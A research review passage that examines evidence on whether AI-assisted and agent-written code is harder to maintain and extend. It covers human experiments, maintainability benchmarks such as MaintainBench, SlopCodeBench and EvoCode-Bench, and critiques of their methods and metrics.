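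Some of the original solutions written with AI were very large. The median solution added 123 lines with AI and 166 without, but four of the AI-assisted solutions added more than 2,000 lines, while the longest solution without AI added 660. One developer added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. Given what Sjøberg and colleagues found about size, one would expect later developers to lose time on such solutions, and comparing medians would largely miss this. Borg and colleagues looked for signs that developers who inherited larger solutions felt less productive, and found no clear pattern.

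### CodeHealth

The clearest difference in Phase 2 was in CodeHealth, the code-smell score. When the first developer was a habitual AI user, the Bayesian analysis estimated that AI use raised the finished program's score by 0.10 points, with a range of 0.02 to 0.19. That is small on a ten-point scale, but the score averages over about 50 files, of which the typical developer edited four. The increase is also about half the standard deviation between solutions. Starting from code by an advanced Java programmer instead of a beginner had a larger effect, 0.16 points.

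The two groups' solutions tended to have different code smells. Developers who started from AI-assisted code were more likely to make an already complicated method worse (55% of solutions, against 31%). The search method in that code tended to have several logical branches already, and the cost filter added another. Developers who started from the other code more often passed long lists of simple values between methods, because that code split the work into smaller pieces. The starting code clearly influenced how developers made the change, but it had no measurable effect on how long they took.

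There are reasons to give CodeHealth less weight than completion time. Borg's employer, CodeScene, makes the tool, and three of his co-authors work for a consultancy that sells AI-assisted software delivery. Borg and others connected with CodeScene produced most of the evidence the paper cites that CodeHealth predicts maintenance costs and defects. For this experiment, the researchers also lowered the thresholds for two code smells to make the score more sensitive to small programs. They registered their measures in advance and published their data and scripts, which limits the room for bias. But code with slightly higher scores was not reliably faster to change in this experiment.

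The experiment is also a poor guide to code written by agents. The most common tools in Phase 1 were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, in their late-2024 versions. A few participants let the AI write large parts of the solution, but the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. In almost every case, a person decided how the parts of the code should fit together, a decision agents now often make.

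### What first authors know about their own code

Everyone in Phase 2 was new to the code. That made the comparison fair, but it removed an advantage that human-written code often has, an author who is still around and remembers how it works. If developers who use AI learn less about the code they produce, later changes could become harder even if the code is just as good.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) ran an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third. The tasks and their order varied between participants so that an easy task would not always be in the same condition. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they would be tested on their understanding.

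The researchers then planted faults in all three pieces of code, for example by reversing a condition or changing a number by one. The third piece was a ready-made solution that the participants had never seen. The participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it.

| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
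| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. All three differences are significant, although the one between self-written and AI-assisted code is only narrowly so (p = 0.043). The unseen code had five faults instead of four, so its figures are not exactly comparable. Most of the unseen solutions also came from an AI model, which suggests that people did better on their own AI-assisted code because they had worked with it, not because of who or what wrote it.

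The loss of understanding was small compared with the time saved. Participants took an average of 14.5 minutes to write a method with AI and almost 25 minutes without, and then took 30 seconds longer to search the AI-assisted code for faults. But they also missed more faults in it, and a missed fault can take far more than ten minutes to deal with later. Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the AI's code were slower to find the faults.

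Finding faults is only a partial substitute for making a change. Both require understanding what the code does, but a change also requires deciding where the new behaviour belongs and not breaking what already works. Each task here was a single method, so there was little structure to get wrong. Participants also said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. A colleague who takes over the code has no such memories, so Oertel and colleagues measured what developers remembered of their code more than how maintainable it was.

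In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used an agent that edited the code directly. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own programs, with only the chatbot to help. Few had expected to be asked for an extension.

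The students with the agent built better programs at first but understood them less well. When shown two pieces of code that did the same thing, they picked out the one from their own program 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. Yet the two groups did about equally well on the extension. The agent group met 4 percentage points more of the requirements, with a confidence interval from 16 points fewer to 24 points more.

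The researchers used a statistical model to divide this difference into parts:

- a better first program: +18 points
- weaker understanding of it: −20 points
- everything else: +6 points

These add up to the overall difference of 4 points. On this account, the agent group had an easier starting point but was less able to build on it. The same could happen in a company whose developers supervise agents, and an experiment that recorded only the final scores would show no effect.

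However, the division is less certain than the total. The researchers assigned students to the agent or the chatbot at random, but they couldn't assign how well each student understood the code. More careful students may understand and extend their programs better whichever tool they use. The scoring also exaggerates the value of a good first program. Six of the extension's 12 requirements fail automatically if the original game lacks a basic feature, such as a way to place symbols or detect a win. A student could lose marks for a mistake in the original game even if the new code was right.

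Students supervised a model from April 2025 as it built a small game and then extended the game themselves, which is also very different from a professional team taking over agent-written software. None of these experiments compared developers changing an unfamiliar program written entirely by an agent with developers making the same change to a human-written version. Patel and colleagues did compare agent-written and human-written code directly, but they used an agent to make the later change.

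## The same later change applied to different versions of one program

A human's code and an agent's code can differ in length, style and correctness, so if a later change is harder to make in one than the other, it's unclear which difference is responsible. Some researchers instead vary a program's structure while keeping its required behaviour and the requested change the same. If an editor then does better with one version, structure should be the reason, provided both versions worked before the change.

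### MaintainBench

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, define maintainability as the expected cost of all future changes to a program. If C₁ is the first version, C₂ the next and so on, this cost is:

M(C₁) = E[M(C₁ → C₂) + γM(C₂ → C₃) + γ²M(C₃ → C₄) + …]

The discount factor γ gives distant changes less weight. Nobody can run every possible future, so the researchers keep only the first term and average it over N different changes:

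M̂(C₁) = ΣM(C₁ → C₂) / N

This estimate ignores everything after the first change, so a clumsy patch that makes the next change harder counts for nothing.

Their benchmark, MaintainBench, takes short Python problems from five existing benchmarks, ranging from beginners' exercises to programming competitions. It changes each problem in four ways:

- functional extension: the original function becomes one part of a larger program
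- interface modification: the function gains new optional parameters, while old calls keep working
- data structure transformation: the program has to use, say, a dictionary or a tree instead of a list
- error handling: the program has to detect and report particular errors

OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the changed problems with solutions and tests, which programmers then corrected.

In the experiment, each method being compared first writes a program for every original problem. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, then modifies every program to meet the new requirements. Wang and colleagues record pass@5 after the modification, the number of lines changed (also as a share of the original program), and how similar the program's syntax trees are before and after. A syntax tree represents the code's nested structure, and identical trees score 1.

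One of the methods compared is the paper's own system, MaintainCoder, in which several language-model agents divide the work. They analyse the requirements, choose design patterns (standard ways of arranging classes), draft and review a class structure, write the code, and debug it for up to five rounds. The simplest baseline is to prompt a model directly for the program.

On the 200 changed problems from APPS, a benchmark of mixed difficulty, the editor's pass@5 was 35.5% when GPT-4o-mini had written the first version directly and 45.0% when MaintainCoder had written it using the same model. The share of lines changed, which can exceed 100% when a change involves more lines than the program had, fell from 140% to 29%, and syntax-tree similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.80. Of these measures, only the share of lines changed improved by more than 60% on APPS, although the abstract of *MaintainCoder*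 in the NeurIPS conference proceedings reports that much improvement for all of them.

The static measures gave conflicting results. With DeepSeek-V3 on the beginners' problems from HumanEval, MaintainCoder's programs had a worse Maintainability Index than the directly generated ones (64 against 80) but a better cyclomatic complexity (1.9 against 3.0).

### One problem and two starting programs

In one competition problem in the paper, m copies of a list of numbers form a circle, and the program must count the unbroken segments whose sum is divisible by k. The count can be huge, so the program returns only its remainder after division by 1,000,000,007. GPT-4o-mini's program is a single function of 19 lines. MaintainCoder's has one class for the circle, one for the counting and one that connects them, and is about 100 lines long, including comments.

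Suppose a new requirement lets the caller replace 1,000,000,007 with another number, while old calls still work. The benchmark's instructions describe this kind of interface modification. In the single function, the editor changes two lines to add a parameter and remove the fixed value. In MaintainCoder's program, the editor has to change four lines because the new parameter must pass through the outer function and the connecting class.

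MaintainCoder's version needs twice as many edited lines as the other version, but the edits change only 4% of its lines (4 of 100), compared with 11% (2 of 19). Measured by the share of lines changed, the longer program looks more than twice as maintainable.

Both programs are also wrong, because they miss every segment that wraps from the end of the list to its start. For example, a circle of three ones has three segments with an even sum, each a pair of neighbours, but both programs count only two. An editor who added only the new parameter would therefore fail any hidden test that depends on such a segment, however well the starting code was arranged.

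### Mistakes in the first version

Such mistakes matter because the editor in MaintainBench modifies the first method's program even if it doesn't work. GPT-4o-mini solved only 24% of the original CodeContests competition problems even with five attempts, so most follow-on tasks started from a faulty program. MaintainCoder's first versions were more often correct, partly because its agents could debug against one of the tests.

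| Source of problems | Original problem solved: direct | Original problem solved: MaintainCoder | Changed problem solved: direct | Changed problem solved: MaintainCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.0% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| MBPP | 80.0% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| APPS | 44.0% | 54.0% | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| CodeContests | 24.2% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 32.6% |
| xCodeEval | 9.4% | 21.9% | 23.4% | 23.4% |

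GPT-4o-mini wrote the first versions and made the changes in every row. MaintainCoder's average lead was about 10 points on the original problems and 6 on the changed ones. On HumanEval, where the first versions were equally good, its lead after the change was 3 points, or 4 of 132 tasks. The results with DeepSeek-V3 are similar, but on APPS MaintainCoder's lead grew from 4 points on the originals to 8.5 after the change, so mistakes in the first versions may not explain its whole lead after the change.

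Wang and colleagues also removed parts of MaintainCoder to see which ones mattered. Without the agent that reviews the class structure, the success rate on the changed CodeContests problems fell by less than a percentage point. Without the debugging agent, it fell from 32.6% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 34.1% to 25.8% with DeepSeek-V3, slightly below the 26.5% for programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote directly. The programs still had the design patterns, which don't seem to have helped much unless the code also worked.

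### A stronger editor and a smaller diff

GPT-4o-mini was a weak editor even in 2025, and a weak editor could exaggerate the value of good structure, or hide it by failing on every version. Wang and colleagues repeated the APPS test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor. Gemini solved 62.5% of the changed problems when it started from programs that GPT-4o-mini had written directly, and 63.5% when it started from MaintainCoder's versions. MaintainCoder's lead was 1 point, down from 9.5 when GPT-4o-mini was the editor.

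For code by DeepSeek-V3, however, MaintainCoder's lead stayed at 8.5 points, 75.0% against 66.5%. Part of this may come from the extra reasoning MaintainCoder does before writing. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step first, the editor solved 72.0%, reducing the lead to 3 points.

The programs are also too short for structure to matter much. The figures for APPS imply that a typical direct solution had about 12 lines and a MaintainCoder one about 65. The editor received the whole program in its prompt and returned a complete new version, so it never had to search for the right place to make a change, which can be most of the work in a repository of 100,000 lines.

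MaintainCoder's programs are longer, which also explains much of why a smaller share of their lines changed. In all five sets of problems, the editor changed more lines in MaintainCoder's programs than in the direct ones, for example 19 instead of 17 on APPS. Length also inflates syntax-tree similarity, because adding one function to a long program leaves most of its tree unchanged.

Changing only a few lines doesn't guarantee maintainable code. In the receipt program that taxes the whole order, an editor could add one line that subtracts 15% of each book's price from the total. This changes much less code than a rewrite, but the subtraction would still depend on the wrong tax, and the next tax change would need another line like it. MaintainBench encourages such patches by telling the editor to make "as few changes as possible".

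### Clean and unclean versions of the same repository

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, avoid several of these problems. They used whole repositories, most with tens of thousands of lines or more, and both versions of each repository had to pass its tests before the later change. They work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, a tool that checks code against a list of rules. In their experiment, "cleaner" means breaking fewer of those rules.

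They built six pairs of repositories, three mainly in Java and three mainly in Python. For half the pairs, an agent made a clean repository worse by duplicating logic, merging small functions into larger ones and adding code that never runs. For the other half, an agent cleaned up an untidy repository by working through SonarQube's list of violations. The agents reran the tests as they went, to keep the program's behaviour the same. Three of the repositories are private, so the model under test cannot have seen them in training.

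The two methods produced quite different pairs. Making one private repository worse raised its violations from 94 to 2,825 and nearly doubled its cognitive complexity per thousand lines. Cleaning the public project genie cut its violations from 1,262 to 152 but lowered its complexity by only 5%, so half the pairs test the effect of tidiness more than that of structure.

Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks with help from agents. Fourteen needed changes in several modules, and 13 involved one particularly complicated part of the code. The other six were controls, set in code that was identical in both versions. The task descriptions gave only the required behaviour and named no files, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. The researchers checked that their own solution passed the hidden tests on both versions and that the unmodified repositories failed them.

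Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. The table shows how its results on the cleaner code differed from those on the messier code.

| Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|
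| several modules (14) | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| one complicated area (13) | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| controls (6) | 0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| all (33) | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The 75% fall in the controls comes from three re-reads on a single task. Output tokens fell by 8.5% overall. The agent read 3% more distinct files, so the saving came from returning to files less often.

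Two of the tasks show when cleaner code saves work. In commons-bcel, a library for working with compiled Java code, the agent had to add information to a printed listing. The messier version handled every type of instruction in two huge functions, while the cleaner one had a named function for each group of instructions. In the cleaner version, the agent could search for the right names, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In genie, the agent had to limit the number of active jobs on a cluster. The cleanup had split up the code around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens on the cleaner version.

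### How far to trust the 7% saving

The average saving of 7% is plausible but not firmly established, because token use varied widely. Excluding the control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer tokens on the cleaner version to 44% more. Even with the same task and code, the run that used the most tokens out of ten typically used 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest. In the control tasks, where the agent worked on identical code, token use still differed by 3.8%, in the opposite direction.

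Trivedi and Schmitt also discarded the roughly one in ten runs that were more than 50% above or below their group's median. This reduces noise, but if messy code occasionally causes an agent to search for a very long time, it also removes the runs that would show this.

Comments could have distorted the comparison too, because the two versions of some repositories had different amounts of them. The researchers made the comments in four of the pairs as similar as they could and reran the tasks, and the savings remained. In the pair with the largest imbalance, the cleaner version went from using 1% more input tokens to using 18% fewer. Some of that came from having less text to read, but a 13% saving remained after they adjusted for file length.

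The researchers list several limits. They chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote the tasks, so any bias in those choices affects the results. They tested only one model in one harness, after dropping the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because it failed too often. They also did not check whether the agent broke existing tests outside the hidden ones, so the messier code could have caused more regressions without affecting the scores.

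The tasks targeted the places where the versions differed most. This makes the lack of any effect on success more convincing, but it also means that the token savings may be smaller on ordinary tasks. However, an agent that already passes 92% of the tests has little room to improve, so cleanliness might still affect success on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do.

### Refactoring code with different CodeHealth scores

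Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked whether CodeHealth, CodeScene's code-smell score, predicts how safely a model can edit a file. They selected 5,000 Python solutions to competition problems, half scoring at least 9 and half scoring lower. Each had 60 to 120 lines and at least one code smell. The models had to refactor each file, that is, improve its design without changing what it does. A refactoring counted as broken if any test then failed.

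| Editor | Broken, score of 9 or more | Broken, score below 9 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 44.3% | 59.4% | −15.1 points (−17.9 to −12.4) |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 19.3% | 27.8% | −8.6 points (−10.9 to −6.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | −2.7 points (−7.1 to +1.6) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | −1.4 points (−4.0 to +1.2) |

Five medium-sized open models all had statistically significant differences, the largest for Gemma and the smallest for Qwen. The differences for the two Anthropic systems are not significant, but they come from only 1,000 files, and the interval for Sonnet includes a difference almost as large as Qwen's.

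The CodeHealth score is a poor guide to individual files. Borg and colleagues combined it with file length and a measure of how predictable the code was to the model to predict which refactorings would break. The predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three measures.

This is also a weaker design than a minimal pair, because the files with high and low scores are different programs. Harder competition problems may lead to more tangled solutions that are also easier to break, and the researchers controlled only for length. Refactoring adds no new behaviour, so the experiment measures only regressions. Borg and colleagues also acknowledge that maintainability hardly matters in competitions, where the code comes from.

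Claude Code's failure rate was low partly because many of its changes were minor. In more than 60% of the files it refactored successfully, the CodeHealth score did not change, because the agent had mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout. Such edits rarely break a file, whatever its structure, so they are a weak test of whether structure affects the agent's failure rate.

CodeScene presents the findings more strongly than the paper does. Borg says in *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, a page about the company's research, that higher CodeHealth lowers the risk "across all evaluated models", but the paper found no clear trend for Claude Code.

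### Checking structure without a further change

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, judge maintainability by inspecting the code after an agent has edited it. Their benchmark has 21 small C++ repositories, each designed to lead the agent into a particular shortcut. An agent passes if its code passes both the hidden tests and a hidden structural check, which often looks for telltale text in the code. Of 483 results from 23 combinations of model and set-up, 64 (13%) passed the tests but failed the structural check.

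In one task, an agent has to extend an addition function to more number types. Most of the 23 agents wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, which works but fails the check. The approved solution is a single general function that handles every type, including ones nobody has requested yet.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the copies make future changes harder, because each new type needs another one. But the next copy is a single line, which any current agent could add in seconds. A follow-on test would have an agent add another type and measure the effort, and might well find no difference between versions. The structural check shows that an agent ignored a design principle, but not that doing so would make later changes harder.

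Eleven of the 21 tasks involve several changes in a row, each building on the code from the previous step. The success rate on these was 21%, compared with 54% on the single edits. However, the benchmark grades only the final code, and the longer tasks require more work, so the gap doesn't show that early shortcuts made the later steps fail.

### Whether structure affects success or cost

The results so far suggest that code structure affects success mainly for weaker models, and token use for stronger agents. The five medium-sized models broke poorly structured files more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved its tasks equally well on clean and messy code, but probably used somewhat more tokens on the messy code. Patel and colleagues found that static measures didn't predict which starting version an agent could successfully change, which also suggests that structure has little effect on success.

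The way the models worked may explain part of the difference. Borg and colleagues' medium-sized models had to return the whole refactored file in one reply, so any misunderstanding ended up in the result. Claude Code can reread a file and correct its mistakes, so confusing code causes extra work instead of failure. This only helps while the agent has time and tokens left, but a 7% increase would rarely use them up.

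These experiments can't rule out an effect on strong agents' success, because the tasks were either easy or very short. A better test would use verified code in large repositories and changes that the agent completes only about half the time.

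## Agents extending their own programs as requirements are added

Most of the experiments so far involved a single later change. Poor structure may do more harm over a series of changes, because an agent that adds one feature awkwardly has to build the next on top of it. Several benchmarks test this by having an agent repeatedly extend its own code as requirements are added.

CodeFlowBench, an early benchmark of this kind, left the agent little to design. According to Orlanski and colleagues, it splits a finished solution into subproblems and presents them in order of dependency, so the agent doesn't choose how to divide the program. Benchmarks that replay a project's recorded history have a similar limitation. In SlopCodeBench, the agent starts from an empty folder and decides the program's structure itself. The May 2026 version has 36 problems with three to eight steps each, for a total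 of 196 steps, and the paper reports results for 15 models.

### One program in five steps

One of the problems is a command-line tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive in this order:

1. The tool reads a folder of Python files and a list of rules, and prints every match. A rule is either an exact piece of text or a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters.
2. The tool also searches JavaScript and C++, and a rule can apply to only some of the languages.
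3. Rules can describe the structure of code, using placeholders. The pattern `$X == $X` would find every comparison of an expression with itself, because a repeated placeholder has to match the same text each time.
4. Rules can select code by its grammatical type, and the tool can replace what it finds.
5. The tool also searches Go, Rust and Java.

An agent could pass every test of step 1 with code that checks for Python in a dozen places, but it would then have to edit all of them at steps 2 and 5. If it had kept a single list of languages, with the file extensions and parser for each, it would add two entries at step 2 and three at step 5. An agent that assumed all rules were text patterns would have trouble at step 3, which requires a parser because a regular expression can't reliably tell where a nested expression ends.

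*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post by one of the benchmark's developers, shows how three models handled step 3 in an earlier release. Claude Opus 4.5 added a branch for the new kind of rule to its existing search function and put the parsing in a separate class. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made its existing function skip the new rules and handled them elsewhere, so changing the output format would now require edits in four places. GPT-5.2-Codex added a second loop to its search function, which grew to more than 140 lines.

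The post also describes a circuit simulator for which Opus 4.5 copied a 65-line function that reads numbers and changed the copy to accept unknown values. One extra parameter would have made most of the copy unnecessary. But the agent edited neither function in the remaining four steps, so this technical debt had apparently caused no extra editing by the end.

### Open interfaces, hidden tests and no memory

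The instructions in SlopCodeBench describe only a program's commands, inputs and outputs. They don't name functions, classes or files, because that would make some design decisions for the agent. The tests also check only the program's external behavior and ignore harmless formatting differences, so they accept any internal design. They would work for any programming language, although Orlanski and colleagues tested only Python to limit the cost.

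The agent never sees the tests or their results, because tests can reveal a suitable design and the unusual cases a careful programmer would think of. Each step also starts without the earlier conversation, which should make a confusing design harder to extend.

When the tests are hidden, an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the state of its code. Some tests check behaviour that the agent has to infer, such as a sorting rule that appears only in an example. An agent that misreads the instructions gets no feedback, so it carries the misreading into every later step.

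### Erosion and verbosity

SlopCodeBench also scores the code itself with two static measures. Structural erosion is meant to capture the habit of adding more and more logic to functions that are already complicated. Each function f first gets a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

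erosion = Σ mass(f) for functions with CC(f) > 10 / Σ mass(f) for all functions

Suppose the receipt program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculate the total | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| read the order | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| print the receipt | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only the first function exceeds the limit, so erosion is 160 / 200 = 0.80. If a programmer splits that function into two, with complexities of 9 and 8, erosion drops to 0, although the program still contains the same decisions. In a small program, a minor edit can therefore change the score a lot.

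Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

verbosity = (lines that match a pattern or are duplicates) / all lines

If 50 of a program's 200 lines match a pattern, 30 are duplicates, and 10 are in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 0.35.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a program for managing resources, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeats the same two branches for each of seven options.

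### Comparison with human repositories

Programs written by people also get messier, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 public Python repositories. They sampled up to 30 commits from each and treated these as equivalent to an agent's steps.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |
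| Increase in verbosity per step or sampled commit | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of repositories |

The agents' code scores about twice as high on both measures. Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had almost the same averages as the rest (0.33 for erosion and 0.21 for verbosity), so popular projects with strict reviewers don't explain the difference.

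The rates of increase are harder to compare. A step in SlopCodeBench adds a whole feature to a young program, while the sampled commits come from projects that may already have hundreds of thousands of lines. One feature hardly changes the average in a project that large. The researchers also based the verbosity patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may miss habits that are more common in people. Settling the comparison would require human programmers to work through the same 36 problems.

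### Solve rates

Orlanski and colleagues count a step as solved in three ways:

- strict: the program passes all tests of this step and of every earlier one
- isolated: it passes all tests of this step
- core: it passes the tests of behaviour that this step's instructions state or show explicitly

In the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest strict and isolated rates (14.8% and 28.1%), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate (67.3%). No model solved every step of any problem. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that lists 34 runs and includes newer models.

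| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
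| MiniMax M2.7, high | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 |

Progress on the strict score has been slow. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 steps, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Higher effort settings don't reliably improve the score. Opus 5.5 cost about four times as much per step at the extra-high setting as at medium, and solved slightly fewer steps.

The strict rate is low partly because one early mistake counts against every later step. If an agent gets one case wrong at step 2 of 8 and never fixes it, it scores 1 out of 8, even if all its other work is perfect. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 steps, but at 26 of those steps its program failed at least one test of earlier work. The totals don't show how many of these failures carried over from earlier steps and how many were new regressions.

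### Whether erosion makes later steps fail

Over the course of a problem, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost per step grew 2.2-fold. Erosion rose over the same period. But later steps may be harder, and they also come when the program is longer, which makes it more expensive to read however well organized it is. These trends alone therefore don't show that erosion made later steps more expensive or more likely to fail.

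Orlanski and colleagues measured how well the state of the code after one step predicts the outcome of the next. Erosion had practically no correlation with the next step's pass rate (−0.018). The correlation stayed weak when they moved the complexity limit to 8 or 12 or counted size differently, reaching −0.136 at most. Program length was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.212 with the pass rate and 0.502 with the cost, compared with 0.167 between erosion and cost. Sjøberg and colleagues similarly found that human developers' effort depended on the size of files and hardly on their code smells.

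A near-zero correlation doesn't rule out an effect, because other differences between problems could mask it. The researchers also tried changing erosion directly by prompting the agent to keep its code clean and avoid long functions, deep nesting and needless checks.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt → clean-code prompt | Strict | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
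| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

The cleaner programs led to slightly fewer solved steps on average, whereas more would be expected if erosion were a major cause of failure. A different prompt that told the agent to plan before coding also reduced erosion without raising the strict rate. The two prompts increased the cost per step by 12% on average, and in most cases quality still declined from its better starting level. The leaderboard shows no clear advantage for clean code either, since GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 runs and the second-highest strict rate.

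The prompt experiment is suggestive, but each figure comes from a single run, and the fall in GPT-5.5's strict rate amounts to only 11 steps. The prompt also stayed in place throughout, so it affected both the starting code and how the agent made each later change. An agent focused on keeping functions short may pay less attention to unusual cases, which could hide a benefit from the cleaner code. Isolating the effect of the code would require a paired test, but SlopCodeBench has only one version of the program at each step, the one the agent has just written.

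### Starting each round from reference code

EvoCode-Bench has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in all, with a reference solution for every round. The agent keeps one conversation and one set of files throughout a task. After each round, Shen and colleagues test the code against all the requirements that still apply, and the agent receives the next request only if it passes.

In the longest tasks, many rounds require the agent to revise earlier decisions. In one, the agent builds a data-processing tool that records checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed). Round 5 replaces the checksum method and moves the checksums into a central file, round 10 renames the field that holds them, and round 15 changes a different checksum used for snapshots. An agent that left some of the old method in place at round 5 could still have problems with it at round 10.

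Shen and colleagues score agents in two ways. In the first, an agent makes four attempts at each whole task, and a round counts as solved if any attempt passes it. Rounds after a failure count as zero. In the second, the agent makes one attempt at each round, starting from the reference solution to all earlier rounds. Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher when starting from the reference code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0% with its own code and 76.7% with the reference code, and Opus 4.6 scored 44.0% and 78.9%.

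Shen and colleagues conclude that the state of the agent's own code drives much of this gap. However, the rule of stopping at the first failure would produce a large gap even if agents' code were as good as the reference. Take an agent that passes 75% of rounds whichever code it starts from, and a task of nine rounds. From reference code it scores 75%. On its own code, the score depends on whether repeated attempts help:

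- If each attempt at a round is a matter of luck, the best of four attempts gives an average score of about 65%.
- If the agent always fails the same quarter of the rounds, repeated attempts don't help, and the average is about 31%.

The stopping rule alone could therefore create a gap of 10 to 44 points. The three strongest agents, which scored 74% to 79% when starting from reference code, had gaps of 22 to 35 points.

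The results by round are a better guide. The table shows how many of the 338 combinations of agent and task passed each of the first five rounds in at least one attempt. Dividing each figure by the one above it gives the success rate among combinations that reached that round.

| Round | Passed, out of all combinations | Passed, out of those that passed the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | |
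| 2 | 36.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 93% |

The middle column falls steeply, but the right-hand column doesn't. Agents whose code still worked usually passed the next round, and did so more often than the average for all agents starting from reference code, which was 52 to 57% at rounds 3 to 8. Their code wasn't necessarily better than the reference, because the combinations that survive tend to be strong agents on easy tasks, with up to four attempts. But the right-hand column gives no sign that working code becomes harder to extend in later rounds.

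Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of their failed rounds when they started from reference code. Some of that is luck, since the figure was already 15% at round 1, where both runs start from the same files. The score counts rounds an agent never reached as failures. If the 57% figure does too, many of those rounds provide no evidence about the agent's own code.

A fairer comparison would use only the rounds that an agent reached, with the same number of attempts starting from its own code as from the reference code. The agent's code at those rounds is verified, so this would mainly test its structure. The agent's memory would still differ between the two runs, because the agent didn't work through the earlier rounds of the reference code.

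In 87 to 90% of failed rounds, the agent had not implemented something that the instructions required. A language model labelled the cause of each failure, and the researchers checked the labels. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures in rounds that extended a program, but 11.2% in rounds that corrected earlier behaviour. When a round contradicted an earlier requirement, 14.9% of failures occurred because the agent left the old behaviour in place.

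### Larger steps and newer models

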